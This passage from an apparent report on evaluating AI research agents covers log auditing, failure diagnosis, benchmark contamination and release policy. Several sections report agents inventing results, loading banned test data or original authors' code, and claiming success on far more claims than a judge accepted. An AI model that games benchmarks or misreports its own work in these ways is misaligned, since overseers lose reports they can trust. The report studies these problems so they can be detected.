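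### Tracing claims back to the logs

To catch invented results, a checker has to trace each claim in the paper to its source. For a reported accuracy of 87%, the checker finds the command that produced the number, confirms that it ran on the stated data, compares the log with the paper and, ideally, runs the code again, as PaperBench does. The judges in MLR-Bench only read the code and logs, which takes less compute, and they still found invented results that the human reviewers missed.

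Tracing each reported number to its source won't reveal that an agent trained on test questions, because the agent can still report the resulting score accurately. A checker also has to ask where the data came from. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a system that saves a digital fingerprint of every data source, so that an auditor can later establish exactly what a model trained on. Even with a perfect record, honest errors in experimental design can pass both checks.

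Logs are so long that benchmark makers usually have a language model or a simple program read them. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), PaperBench searches its logs for banned web addresses and flags any matches for review. This kind of analysis can also expose faults in a benchmark. Docent, Transluce's tool for reading transcripts, has revealed tasks that no agent could have solved.

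Language models are less dependable for subtler cases. HackBench, a test introduced in *Aligning Autoresearch*, shows that current research agents can't yet pinpoint hacks in logs well enough. In a study summarised in OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an AI auditor caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. Even a fairly careful auditor can produce that ratio. If one run in 20 is a hack, an auditor that catches 98% of hacks only has to wrongly flag just under 8% of honest runs. People then have to read all the flagged logs, or the benchmark will penalise honest agents.

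Automated reading can also be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to investigate a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts. METR still had doubts about the reliability of its AI assistants' analysis. A benchmark run is usually much simpler, but large benchmarks have many runs.

### What manual audits add

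People can notice problems missing from an automated judge's instructions, and they can also check the judge itself. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared an automated scorer with labels agreed by human readers and couldn't establish that the scorer was sensitive enough to rely on. They also warn against claiming too much from an audit. They confirmed incidents in four of the nine leaderboard entries they examined, but this didn't show that the incidents had raised anyone's score.

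Checking whether a score can be trusted mainly takes expert time, both to read logs, as in the shadow evaluations, and to review the tasks beforehand. jonathanpgabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Its makers also had an agent try to cheat on every task, but they acknowledge that flaws may remain. At three hours per task, reviewing all of MLR-Bench would take about 600 hours, not counting the time needed to examine runs.

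Audits therefore tend to cover only a sample. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), which tests agents on training models that handle images as well as text, averages three runs per benchmark but audits only one of them. If that run is flagged, it gets the base model's score, but either of the other two would keep its full score even if it broke a rule. If a team can check only some runs, it makes sense to start with the highest-scoring ones, since they affect the ranking most and may be the most likely to have broken a rule. The sample should also include a few randomly chosen runs, because an agent can invent a mediocre result too.

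## Using diagnosed failures to improve agents

Developers can also use the logs that reveal cheating to see how runs without cheating go wrong. A score of zero shows only that the agent failed, while the log might show that it had a sensible plan but tested it on far too little data. Researchers disagree about how much developers gain by fixing such faults. A change that raises a benchmark score may make the agent better at research in general, or only at that benchmark's tasks.

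### From a failed run to a tested change

To diagnose failures, someone collects trajectories, preferably several per task because a single failure may be bad luck, and then labels the failures. Labels are most reliable when they describe behaviour that two readers would recognise, such as "stopped exploring after five hours". Causes are harder to agree on. Kirgis and colleagues report disagreeing among themselves about why the agents in the shadow evaluations failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or "epistemic lock-in", roughly an attachment to early conclusions. The label matters because it affects which remedy people try. Restarting an agent with an empty memory might fix lock-in but would do little for an agent that has run out of ideas.

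Next, the developer looks for the stage where the run first went wrong. A weak paper may come from a weak analysis, which may come from an experiment that never finished. The developer then changes one component, such as the agent's memory or its debugging instructions, and keeps the model, the budget and the rest of the scaffold unchanged. Removing a component to measure its contribution is called an ablation.

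The last step is to rerun the agent on tasks that weren't used in the diagnosis. Suppose a developer tries ten changes that do nothing, and luck shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the ten will look like an improvement of about 6 points, but that gain will disappear on fresh tasks.

### Five failures in the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures in their runs into five kinds. The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research and based their conclusions on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also didn't backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours but never fundamentally changed direction, even though it had more than 100 hours left. Finally, the agents managed resources badly, and both main runs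 ended with over half of the model budget unspent.

The agents also drifted from their instructions. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent never used its paid credit for the best AI reviewing tool it had.

People assigned these labels after reading a handful of long logs, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily. It therefore helps to check whether the same problems appear in benchmarks with different tasks and scoring.

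### Where a run first goes wrong

*ResearchFlow-Eval* scores each stage of a project separately. Its main task comes from a published paper on predicting movement from brain recordings, which is difficult because the electrodes pick up different neurons from one session to the next. The agent gets the problem, the core idea and the data, and works through seven stages from literature review to finished paper. The benchmark also specifies ten claims that the study has to establish, each with its own criterion. One claim is that the agent's method beats every baseline on data from two monkeys and a human.

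Nine agents averaged 60.9 out of 100 on design and planning, 45.7 on analysis and writing, and 42.2 on running the experiments. Of the four parts of the experimental stage, they did best at building the software (56.8) and worst on the quality of the results (26.8).

An agent can score low on experiments because it was carrying out a bad plan. To check for this, *ResearchFlow-Eval* also runs each stage on its own, starting from the original paper's output for the earlier stages. Given the paper's plan, the three agents tested this way scored between 18.9 and 31.4 points higher on experiments. Codex with GPT-5.5, for example, went from about 40 to 60. Part of the apparent weakness in execution therefore came from earlier stages. The gain probably overstates how bad the agents' own plans were, though, because the rubric is based on the same paper as the plan, and an agent following an equally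 sound plan of its own would match the rubric less closely.

The agents were also poor judges of their own progress. In the first round of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight of the ten claims, but an LLM judge found that only three of Sol's and four of Astra's met their criteria. Across all nine agents, the judge accepted 14 of 90 claims. A stricter judge model accepted only five, so the exact count is uncertain, but few claims met their criteria under either judge.

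### Small tasks that trip agents up

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AARRI-Bench, a set of 82 short tasks, most of which agents finish in under ten minutes. Researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, wrote the tasks by hand, looking for things that people find easy and agents get wrong. A program determines whether the agent passes, and its individual checks help show whether a failed agent misread the request, edited the wrong file or stopped too soon.

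In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript whose data are fabricated. The final decimal digits of all the results are identical, which a human reader would probably notice. Of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code caught the fabrication. The same model in another scaffold, Hermes Agent, listed lesser flaws but missed it. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations had a similar weakness, burying serious faults among minor ones.

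The three sets of failures overlap, but not completely:

| Shadow evaluations | ResearchFlow-Eval | AARRI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the publication bar | Agents reported success on claims that missed their criteria | Nearly all agents missed the fabricated data |
| Weak response to criticism | Repeated attempts rarely turned an unmet claim into a met one | One agent proposed a rejected idea again in new words |
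| Too little backtracking | One agent made 34 attempts without meeting a single criterion | The best agents passed 10 of 13 tasks on independent judgement, including spotting dead ends |
| Poor use of resources | One agent stopped after 0.3 of its 72 hours | One agent took 131 steps on a short task |
| Drift from instructions | One agent broke the rule to finish each claim before the next | No clear match |

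The agents' most consistent problem is judging quality. Backtracking looks more like a problem with long projects, because the best agents did fairly well when a short task called for independent judgement. Thirteen tasks are too few to be sure.

Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents could do all of the engineering, while *ResearchFlow-Eval* ranks experimental work as the weakest part. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since *ResearchFlow-Eval* counts whether the results support the claims as part of execution. But some of its agents also had ordinary engineering problems. AutoResearchClaw, a system built for research, failed in both of its runs, once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified the dataset.

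### Redesigns that raised scores

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, a 2025 study from Meta by Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, is an early example of diagnosis leading to a redesign. It treats an agent on MLE-bench, the set of Kaggle contests, as a search through possible programs. The search strategy decides which program to work on next, and the operators are steps such as drafting a new program, fixing a crash or improving a program that runs.

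The team began with AIDE, an existing agent that always builds on its best program so far. They tried more sophisticated strategies that also explore less promising programs, since these might lead somewhere better. The new strategies didn't help while AIDE's operators stayed the same, because the operators were the bottleneck. After the team redesigned them, for instance by changing how much of its earlier work the model saw at each step, the choice of strategy began to matter. The best combination of strategy and operators won medals 47.7% of the time on a smaller version of the benchmark, up from 39.6%.

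Varying strategy and operators separately showed which part of the scaffold was holding the agent back, which comparing two finished agents can't do. The gain is modest, about two extra medals across the 22 contests. The study also found a fault in how agents chose their final program. They used its score on their own validation data, and choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the medal rate by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points. Real agents can't see that score, but the gap shows how much they could gain from better selection.

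Since then, developers have begun to automate the diagnosis. Kirgis and colleagues list several such projects, including the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025, which works on coding agents rather than full research agents. A language model reads the log of a failed task and proposes a change, and the agent then edits its own code. The system tests each new version and adds the working ones to an archive of agents to build on. Over many rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

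The underlying model stayed the same throughout each search, so a better model can't explain the gains. Extra computing is harder to rule out, because one of the changes the system discovered was to write several solutions per task and pick the best. A fair comparison would give the original agent the same number of tries.

### Fixes that left the main problem in place

In two attempts from 2026, the fix followed sensibly from the diagnosis but still failed. Before their main runs, Kirgis and colleagues ran pilots on the same two papers with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. The results were too poor to send to the papers' authors, so there are no scores to compare. After reading the logs, the team turned reasoning up and told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a sub-agent judged they had explored enough. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold.

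Literature reviews and writing improved, which the team credits to the extra reasoning. The agents still abandoned ideas after weak tests, and the Personas agent still cut its exploration short. Claude Fable 5 rewrote rules throughout the scaffold based on a single example, a mistake much like those it was supposed to prevent. Because the team changed the reasoning level and the scaffold together, the comparison can't cleanly separate their effects. A bug provided a stronger clue about the scaffold. It forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent only five times, yet the two failed in much the same way, so lost memory probably wasn't the main cause.

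*ResearchFlow-Eval* found that agents in pilot runs stopped after using about 1% of their time. It then changed its instructions to require agents to keep revising each claim until the claim met its criterion or 90% of the budget was used. In the scored runs, Codex with GPT-5.5 still stopped after 0.3 of its 72 hours, or about 0.4%.

Software can enforce behavior that instructions can't. In the repeat of the TabPFN task, the loop that kept restarting GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the underspending, but the agent then spent most of its money trying out ideas before it scaled one up. The loop didn't solve the underlying problem of deciding which experiments to spend money on.

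### Separating the model, the scaffold and the budget

Four of the agents in *ResearchFlow-Eval* are scaffolds that add research skills or a research workflow to GPT-5.5. The benchmark also ran plain Codex with three OpenAI models. Together these runs allow a rough comparison of how much each change is worth:

| What changed | Agent | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0 |
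| Newer model | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.4 |
| Newer model | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 70.6 |
| Added research skills | ARIS with GPT-5.5 | 43.0 |
| Added research skills | Orchestra with GPT-5.5 | 39.2 |
| Research workflow | DeepScientist with GPT-5.5 | 37.3 |
| Research workflow | AutoResearchClaw with GPT-5.5 | 21.4 |

A newer model added up to 25.6 points, while none of the research scaffolds improved on plain Codex. This is evidence against the idea that a better-organised workflow will fix the failures, but it comes from one task, run twice per agent. Two of the scaffolds also received their instructions in a different form, and AutoResearchClaw's score mostly reflects its crashes.

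Every agent had the same GPU and 72-hour limit, with no cap on tokens, but agents differed in how much time and how many tokens they used. Longer runs tended to score higher, although the correlation was moderate (0.47). DeepScientist was the main exception. In its first run, it worked for seven hours and used more than 200 million tokens, but scored only 39.9. It isn't clear whether more time improves the work or better agents keep working for longer. A developer could test this by stopping the same agent at several points and scoring its work so far.

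On AARRI-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Claude Code, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 68.3% in the much simpler Mini-SWE-Agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that elaborate scaffolds hold strong models back. That fits the results of Brilliantov and colleagues, whose minimal agent matched more complex ones, but Mini-SWE-Agent solved only five more of the 82 tasks than Claude Code. If it solved 12 tasks that Claude Code failed, and failed seven that Claude Code solved, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

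### What OpenAI's average hides

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates from OpenAI's November report of how often agents succeed without human help on tasks from the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

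Agents' success varied widely by type of work, which the overall figures of 46% and 35% don't show. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Given this breakdown, it makes more sense to hand over much of the monitoring and keep engineers closely involved in the serving code than to have people check every task equally closely, as a manager who saw only the average might do.

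The average success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, because it depends on which tasks researchers delegate. At the success rates in the breakdown, the average would be 52% if researchers delegated equal numbers of the two kinds of task, and 65.5% if monitoring made up three quarters of the tasks. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its trend.

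We also can't use the trend to separate the effects of the model from those of the scaffold and the budget. The value of the median researcher's daily agent use rose 62% between September and October, and OpenAI lists more expensive models and changes to its scaffolds among the possible reasons. The figures are useful for deciding where to look for faults. But someone has to read the trajectories to learn whether agents with a 25% success rate misunderstand the serving system, write faulty code or fail to test it.

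### Do the gains carry over to fresh tasks?

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* provides the best evidence that changes to an agent can help outside the setting where they were developed. Agents that it improved using one model also did better when they ran on other models, and changes developed on Python tasks helped in other programming languages. If the changes had only exploited quirks of the original tasks, they would probably not have carried over. Still, two kinds of coding have much more in common than coding and choosing a hypothesis.

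AIRS-Bench also provides some support, since a search scaffold of the same general kind as Meta's helped gpt-oss-120b there. This result shows that the general approach works on other machine-learning tasks, but it doesn't test whether the specific changes Meta made after its diagnosis were responsible for the improvement.

ML-Master's results suggest the opposite, since it led MLE-bench but did poorly on ResearchGym. The four research scaffolds in *ResearchFlow-Eval* also did no better than plain Codex on a task their developers hadn't tuned them for. Overfitting could explain this, or the scaffolds may have compensated for weaknesses of older models that GPT-5.5 no longer had.

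Kirgis and colleagues revised their scaffold for the shadow evaluations after pilots on the same two papers they used for the main runs. They kept the changes general, and any overfitting would have made the agents look better than they were. The authors still rejected both papers, so overfitting does not explain the result.

Some developers now check for overfitting as they improve an agent. AIDE2, a 2026 system from the company Weco, tests proposed changes to an agent's tools and instructions on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that raise the score. This is safer than scoring changes on the tasks that prompted them. But an agent can also overfit to the benchmarks used to choose changes, so the developer needs another set of tasks for the final measurement.

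None of these studies carries out the full test on open-ended research. In that test, researchers would diagnose failures on one group of unpublished questions, change one component, and run the old and new versions on a second group with the same model and budget. The people who wrote the questions would then grade both versions' papers without knowing which version wrote which. With 20 new questions and no ties, they would have to prefer the new version's paper on at least 15 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

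## Public release of benchmarks, its gains and risks

To test whether a redesigned agent is better at research, a developer needs tasks that are new to both the agent and its model. Publishing a benchmark reduces the supply of such tasks, but it lets outsiders check the results. Makers can also release only part of a benchmark.

### What a release can contain

| Part | What outsiders can do with it | Main risk |
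|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | See what the benchmark covers | Models learn the tasks in training |
| Data | Rerun the experiments | The test answers may come with the data |
| Verifier | Score their own agents in the same way | Developers can train agents against it |
| Rubrics | Challenge the criteria | Agents learn to satisfy the checklist |
| Reference solutions | Confirm that a task is solvable | Agents copy them |
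| Scaffold | Separate the model's contribution from the software's | Others can build stronger agents with it |
| Trajectories | Look for cheating and diagnose failures | They contain worked solutions |

The parts of a benchmark are more useful together, and also riskier. Someone with only the task descriptions can judge what the benchmark covers but can't score anything. Adding the data and the verifier makes it possible to train an agent on the tasks by trial and error.

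It can also be hard to publish a verifier without giving away the answers. The scoring scripts in AIRS-Bench compare predictions with the test answers in public datasets. Lupidi and colleagues remove those answers from the agent's files, but anyone can download the answers from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models.

### What developers released, and why

In 2024, OpenAI publicly released MLE-bench, a benchmark made up of Kaggle contests. Others can rebuild the datasets and grade submissions, but OpenAI left out its code for running agents at scale, which works only on its own systems. The ethics statement in *MLE-bench* (2024) warns that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the strongest models much faster than human researchers do. One stated reason for the release is to "increase transparency into acceleration risks at research labs".

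OpenAI withheld more when it released PaperBench about six months later. It published the code and a development set of two extra papers, but Starace and colleagues "maintain a held-out set for internal use". They wanted others to measure how well AI can do research on its own, and acknowledged that such AI might produce more capable systems before anyone had properly assessed the risks.

Lupidi and colleagues at Meta released the task definitions and evaluation code for AIRS-Bench "to catalyze further development in autonomous scientific research". Lee and colleagues released their code, data and agent trajectories, and offer *Into the Unknown* as a "testbed for training better agents".

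Ai2's AstaBench is the most complete public release. It includes the benchmark code, a large set of agents, the supporting software and the logs of every reported experiment (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). Ai2 released them because, it says, the question of whether AI can do science "needs open, rigorous measurement that anyone can verify and build on".

### The case for full release

Companies usually report their own agents' scores, and outsiders can check those scores only if they can run the same test. This matters most when a score affects a safety decision. Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench to measure AI autonomy under the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of those companies measured autonomy with a private benchmark, the public would have to take its word for the result.

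AstaBench is an example of an outside check. Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents, some of them commercial products, and found that none of the commercial research agents could attempt the full range of tasks. Asta v0 had the best overall score. Ai2 has a conflict of interest because it built both that agent and the benchmark, but it published the agent's code and logs, so a rival who doubts the ranking can investigate it.

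Shared software also makes results easier to compare. AstaBench's leaderboard marks which agents used its standard search tools, and it calculates every agent's cost from the same saved price list, so a later price cut doesn't make newer agents look more efficient.

A public benchmark also gives small groups access to tasks they lack the resources to build, such as PaperBench's rubrics, which took weeks per paper to create. These groups still have to pay to run the tasks. One full run of MLE-bench takes 1,800 hours of GPU time, and Starace and colleagues estimated that one run of their best o1 agent on all 20 PaperBench papers cost about $8,000 in model fees. They released the cheaper Code-Dev version partly to reduce this cost. Published trajectories help even more, because a student can study how nine agents failed at *Into the Unknown* without paying for any of the runs.

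There is some evidence that outsiders use open benchmarks. Ai2 reported in April 2026 that Elicit, SciSpace, Distyl AI and EvoScientist had submitted agents to AstaBench. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute among the organisations taking up the benchmark, although that link is indirect. Arcadia Impact, which built the Inspect Evals collection with the institute, has been working to add AstaBench to that collection, which would make the benchmark available to many safety researchers. This is good evidence that openness helps a benchmark spread, but weaker evidence for the argument about outside checks, because Ai2 doesn't describe a case in which one of these groups used AstaBench to test a company's claim.

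### Contamination from training data

Ding and colleagues argue that contamination is most serious for benchmarks in which agents reproduce or rediscover published findings, because the models have very probably trained on the papers. For almost all the papers in PaperBench, the original code is online too. Starace and colleagues thought in 2025 that the papers were too recent for this to have affected the models they tested, but warned that it might affect later ones. The papers are probably no longer recent enough to rule this out, so it's hard to say how much of the rise in PaperBench scores comes from better engineering and how much from familiarity with the papers.

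Direct tests on research-agent benchmarks have found little contamination so far. OpenAI's team rewrote the descriptions of all 75 MLE-bench contests to make them hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of the original contests and 8.4% of the rewritten ones. It also did no better on contests whose web pages and winners' discussion posts it seemed to know well. But the margins of error on the two medal rates were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the comparison could have missed an effect of a point or so. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the team did not claim that the result would hold for future ones.

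In a more recent check of stronger models, Brilliantov and colleagues used software that detects copied code to compare their agent's programs with 1,350 human solutions to 30 Kaggle contests. The software flagged none of the 924,750 pairs. They also reason that a model that had memorised a solution could write it out in one go, whereas their agent did much better when it could run and revise its code.

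Both findings are evidence against wholesale copying. They are weaker evidence against the reuse of strategies, since a model may remember which approach won a contest and still need several attempts to get its own version working. *MLE-bench* acknowledges that this kind of reuse is difficult to detect.

Outside research-agent benchmarks, the evidence is more worrying. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines Kimi K3.1 Pro on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying each voice's range. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges from the hidden scoring tests, and it's hard to see how it could have guessed them exactly. While solving tasks normally, it stated a hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. These counts are approximate because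 an automatic judge made them from one attempt per task.

The researchers also reran a test of 89 coding tasks after slightly changing the tasks' requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

Some raw models have the same problem, which could affect PostTrainBench. After answering one question from a test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recovered 96% of HumanEval, 80% of the arithmetic test GSM8K and 35% of GPQA this way. All three are among PostTrainBench's seven tests. Rank and colleagues plan to replace their raw models with newer ones over time. If they chose one like ERNIE, an agent might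 get an excellent score just by teaching the model to present answers it had already memorised.

Developers can prevent much of this. DeepSeek's raw model reproduced only 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia searched its post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. Nvidia found matches for 1,808 questions, 6.0% of the total, and removed the 20,671 training samples involved, which made up only about 0.09% of the data. It could run this search because it had the benchmark questions.

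### Answers found during a test

An agent with web access can find answers that its model never saw in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of this contamination. In the mildest, search results point to the benchmark's own files or to exam websites. In the second, the agent opens a page containing the question or its source, and in the most serious, that page also contains the answer.

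Leaks raised agents' scores by up to an estimated 4% in tests on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the main agent's searches found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of those right, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which its searches turned up only links to benchmark or exam sites. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard, but widely copied questions may be easier.

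Medical questions have short answers that fit on a web page. Few research tasks have such answers, though CORE-Bench comes close because its answer key consists of published numbers. In other benchmarks, the agent can look for code or data instead. Starace and colleagues found that agents had used banned sources, such as the original authors' code, in 10 of 646 PaperBench runs (about 1.5%), and gave those runs a score of zero. The rate was far higher for Claude Opus 4.6 on PostTrainBench, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Agents on that benchmark could load the test data straight from Hugging Face.

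These figures come from different agents and rules, but they suggest that the form of the answer matters a lot. An agent that finds someone else's research code still has to get it working and adapt it, but it can use a file of test questions as is. AIRS-Bench looks exposed in this respect because its task descriptions name the Hugging Face dataset the data come from, and its rules allow internet access.

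### How three leaked tasks change a ranking

Benchmarks for research agents are often small, so a few leaked tasks can matter. PaperBench has 20 papers and AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 20 pass-or-fail tasks, three of which were in agent A's training data. A passes all three and eight of the other 17, for a total of 11. Agent B, which has seen none of the tasks, passes one of the three and nine of the 17, for a total of 10. A scores higher overall, although B passes more of the tasks that neither agent had seen.

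| Scoring method | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task | 11/20 = 55% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Mark A's leaked tasks wrong | 8/20 = 40% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Drop the leaked tasks for both | 8/17 = 47% | 9/17 = 53% |

A leads B on the ordinary score but trails it under both corrections. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks leaked questions wrong. Across 20 tests, this cut ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. The method is harsh because a model could have solved some leaked questions without the leak. Dropping the leaked tasks is fairer if they are about as hard as the rest. Both corrections require knowing which tasks leaked, and nobody has that information for most benchmarks.

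Memorised code can still distort scores when a benchmark gives partial credit. If it raised an agent's score on one PaperBench paper from 30% to 90%, the agent's average over the 20 papers would rise by three points. Two such papers would add six points, more than the 4.2-point gap between AiScientist and GPT-5.5 on the full test.

The logarithmic scale in AIRS-Bench further increases the effect of a leak. In the earlier SVAMP example, where the worst run got nothing right, an agent that copied the answers and scored 99.9% would get a normalised score of 3 ÷ 1.237, or about 2.43. Most agents scored close to zero on that task, so the leak would raise an agent's average over the 20 tasks by about 0.12, while the top three agents were only 0.011 apart.

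A contaminated benchmark can still be useful for comparing scaffolds. *AgentGA* (2026), which tests an agent-building method on public Kaggle contests, cautions that its scores include "whatever public prior knowledge the underlying models bring". But it compares systems running on the same model, so each starts with the same knowledge. The comparison could mislead if one scaffold were better at getting the model to recall old solutions.

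### Ways to release only part of a benchmark

The easiest precaution is a marker string, a long random code that the makers put in every benchmark file. AI developers can filter out any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on the files. The benchmark can stay fully public, but this precaution depends on developers' cooperation and fails when someone copies or translates a task without the string. It also can't protect material that was public before the benchmark existed, such as a published paper or a Kaggle winner's blog post.

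A private test split is a stronger safeguard against contamination. The benchmark's makers publish some tasks for practice and keep others private for the official score, as OpenAI does with its internal PaperBench papers. If an agent does far better on the public tasks than on similar private ones, contamination is a likely reason. However, small splits can reveal only large gaps. For an agent that passes about half of its tasks, the gap between 20 public tasks and 20 private ones would have to be about 31 percentage points to be convincing. With 200 of each, about 10 points would be enough.

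Outsiders can't examine the tasks in a private split for errors or rerun the test. They have to trust whoever holds the split, which for PaperBench is a company whose own models compete. An independent organisation could hold the tasks instead, but testing a model through its developer's servers would still mean sending the tasks to that developer.

The makers can also keep everything private while they score the current agents, then publish it later. Outsiders can then check the results, but the field moves so fast that the agents may be obsolete by that time. Future models can also train on the tasks once they are public, just as they could if the makers had published them at once.

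If tasks have a limited life, developers can also keep replacing them. *MLE-bench* suggested adding new Kaggle contests regularly, but *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) reports that nobody has actively maintained the public evaluation since its release, and that Kaggle has permanently closed two of the contests along with their data. Rank and colleagues also plan to add new tasks, as do Bragg and colleagues. Such plans are hard to sustain because research tasks take so long to build. At three weeks per rubric, a new set of 20 papers for PaperBench would take more than a year of one person's time.

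Automatic generation could lower the cost of producing new benchmarks. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that writes new problems in machine learning and finance. To test for memorisation, the researchers hid parts of each problem that a model couldn't work out from the rest and asked three frontier models to fill them in. The models succeeded much less often on the new problems than on existing benchmarks. But these problems are short, and someone would still need to confirm that a generated research project is worth doing and can be graded.

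Replacing a benchmark's tasks also makes progress harder to measure. If agents score 40% on this year's tasks and 50% on next year's, the new tasks may simply be easier. Benchmark makers can check by running the same agents on both sets, although this roughly doubles the cost of the changeover.

Unpublished questions give the best protection, since no model can have trained on an answer that isn't public and no agent can find it online. Lee and colleagues could therefore give agents open internet access to search the literature as scientists do. The protection weakens after release because future models may train on the problems, the scientists' requirements and the agents' 135 attempts.

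The shadow evaluations keep more material secret. Kirgis and colleagues released the expert reviews for both papers but withheld the agent's TabPFN paper and its detailed logs, so readers can see the score of 1 out of 6 but not the work behind it. Such studies also stay small because experts need days to grade each paper. For a benchmark of any size, a reasonable compromise is to publish most tasks and all the code, keep a private set large enough to reveal contamination, and let an independent group inspect it.

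### Whether publication speeds up AI research

Besides the inflated scores that contamination causes, there is a worry that public benchmarks make agents more capable, and so bring forward the automation of AI research before anyone knows how to manage it. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is plausible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so a task environment with a verifier is ready-made training material.

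People already use public benchmarks to train agents. General Reasoning, a company that builds training environments, hosts one of AstaBench's tests on its platform for "testing and training" agents. In this test, agents set up and run experiments from published machine-learning papers. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* trained agents on 45 public Kaggle contests and held out 14 others for testing. This is legitimate research, and its test scores are meaningful because it kept the two sets separate. It also confirms that a public test can become a training set, but it doesn't show how much faster AI research will go as a result.

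A method for judging open-ended research might have a larger effect than another set of contests. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a verifier able to judge research quality reliably "could drive quick progress using reinforcement learning". Nobody yet knows whether the AI reviewers in their study are reliable enough for this. Publishing a judge that is would be a more serious decision than publishing another scoring script.

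The main argument against withholding benchmarks is that it might barely slow the largest companies. They can build their own training tasks from their researchers' daily work, and OpenAI already measures its agents on such tasks. Withholding would then mostly affect universities, small companies and safety researchers, who have fewer alternatives. The public would also know less about how far the automation of research had gone, which OpenAI hoped MLE-bench would help reveal. But if smaller developers rely on public environments to catch up, publication could let more organisations automate research.

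To settle part of the dispute, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on public research benchmarks and the other on ordinary programming tasks. They could then test both copies on those benchmarks and on unpublished research questions. If the first copy did better only on the benchmarks, it would have learned little beyond those tasks. If it also did better on the unpublished questions, training on the benchmarks would have improved its research ability.

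Even if training on public benchmarks improves companies' agents, private tasks might have improved them just as much. To settle this, companies would have to disclose what share of their training environments comes from public benchmarks, and how much worse their agents perform without that share. The effect on research output should also be measured, since an agent can improve on a test without saving its users any time. A company could give some of its teams an agent trained with public benchmarks and others an agent trained without them, then compare how long similar projects take. If the difference were negligible, there would be little reason to withhold benchmarks for fear of accelerating research. A large difference would strengthen the case for restricting the verifiers and training environments, though not necessarily the trajectories that outsiders need to check results.

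## Who signs and answers for an agent's paper

Agents' papers now appear as preprints, at conferences and in company announcements, and the benchmark results suggest that some of them misreport what the agent did. When a reader finds such a mistake, someone has to explain and correct it. Readers can normally find out who that is from the author line, which also gives credit for the work and a rough idea of how it was done. A single name is enough for all three purposes if one person had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote them up.

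Much of the dispute over authorship of an agent's paper comes from treating credit, responsibility and the description of method as one question. Suppose a biologist asks an agent to find out why a cell culture keeps dying, and two days later receives a sound paper. The agent did most of the work, but only the biologist can answer a letter from the journal. A reader can't learn from either name how many failed analyses came first.

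### Why publishers accept only people

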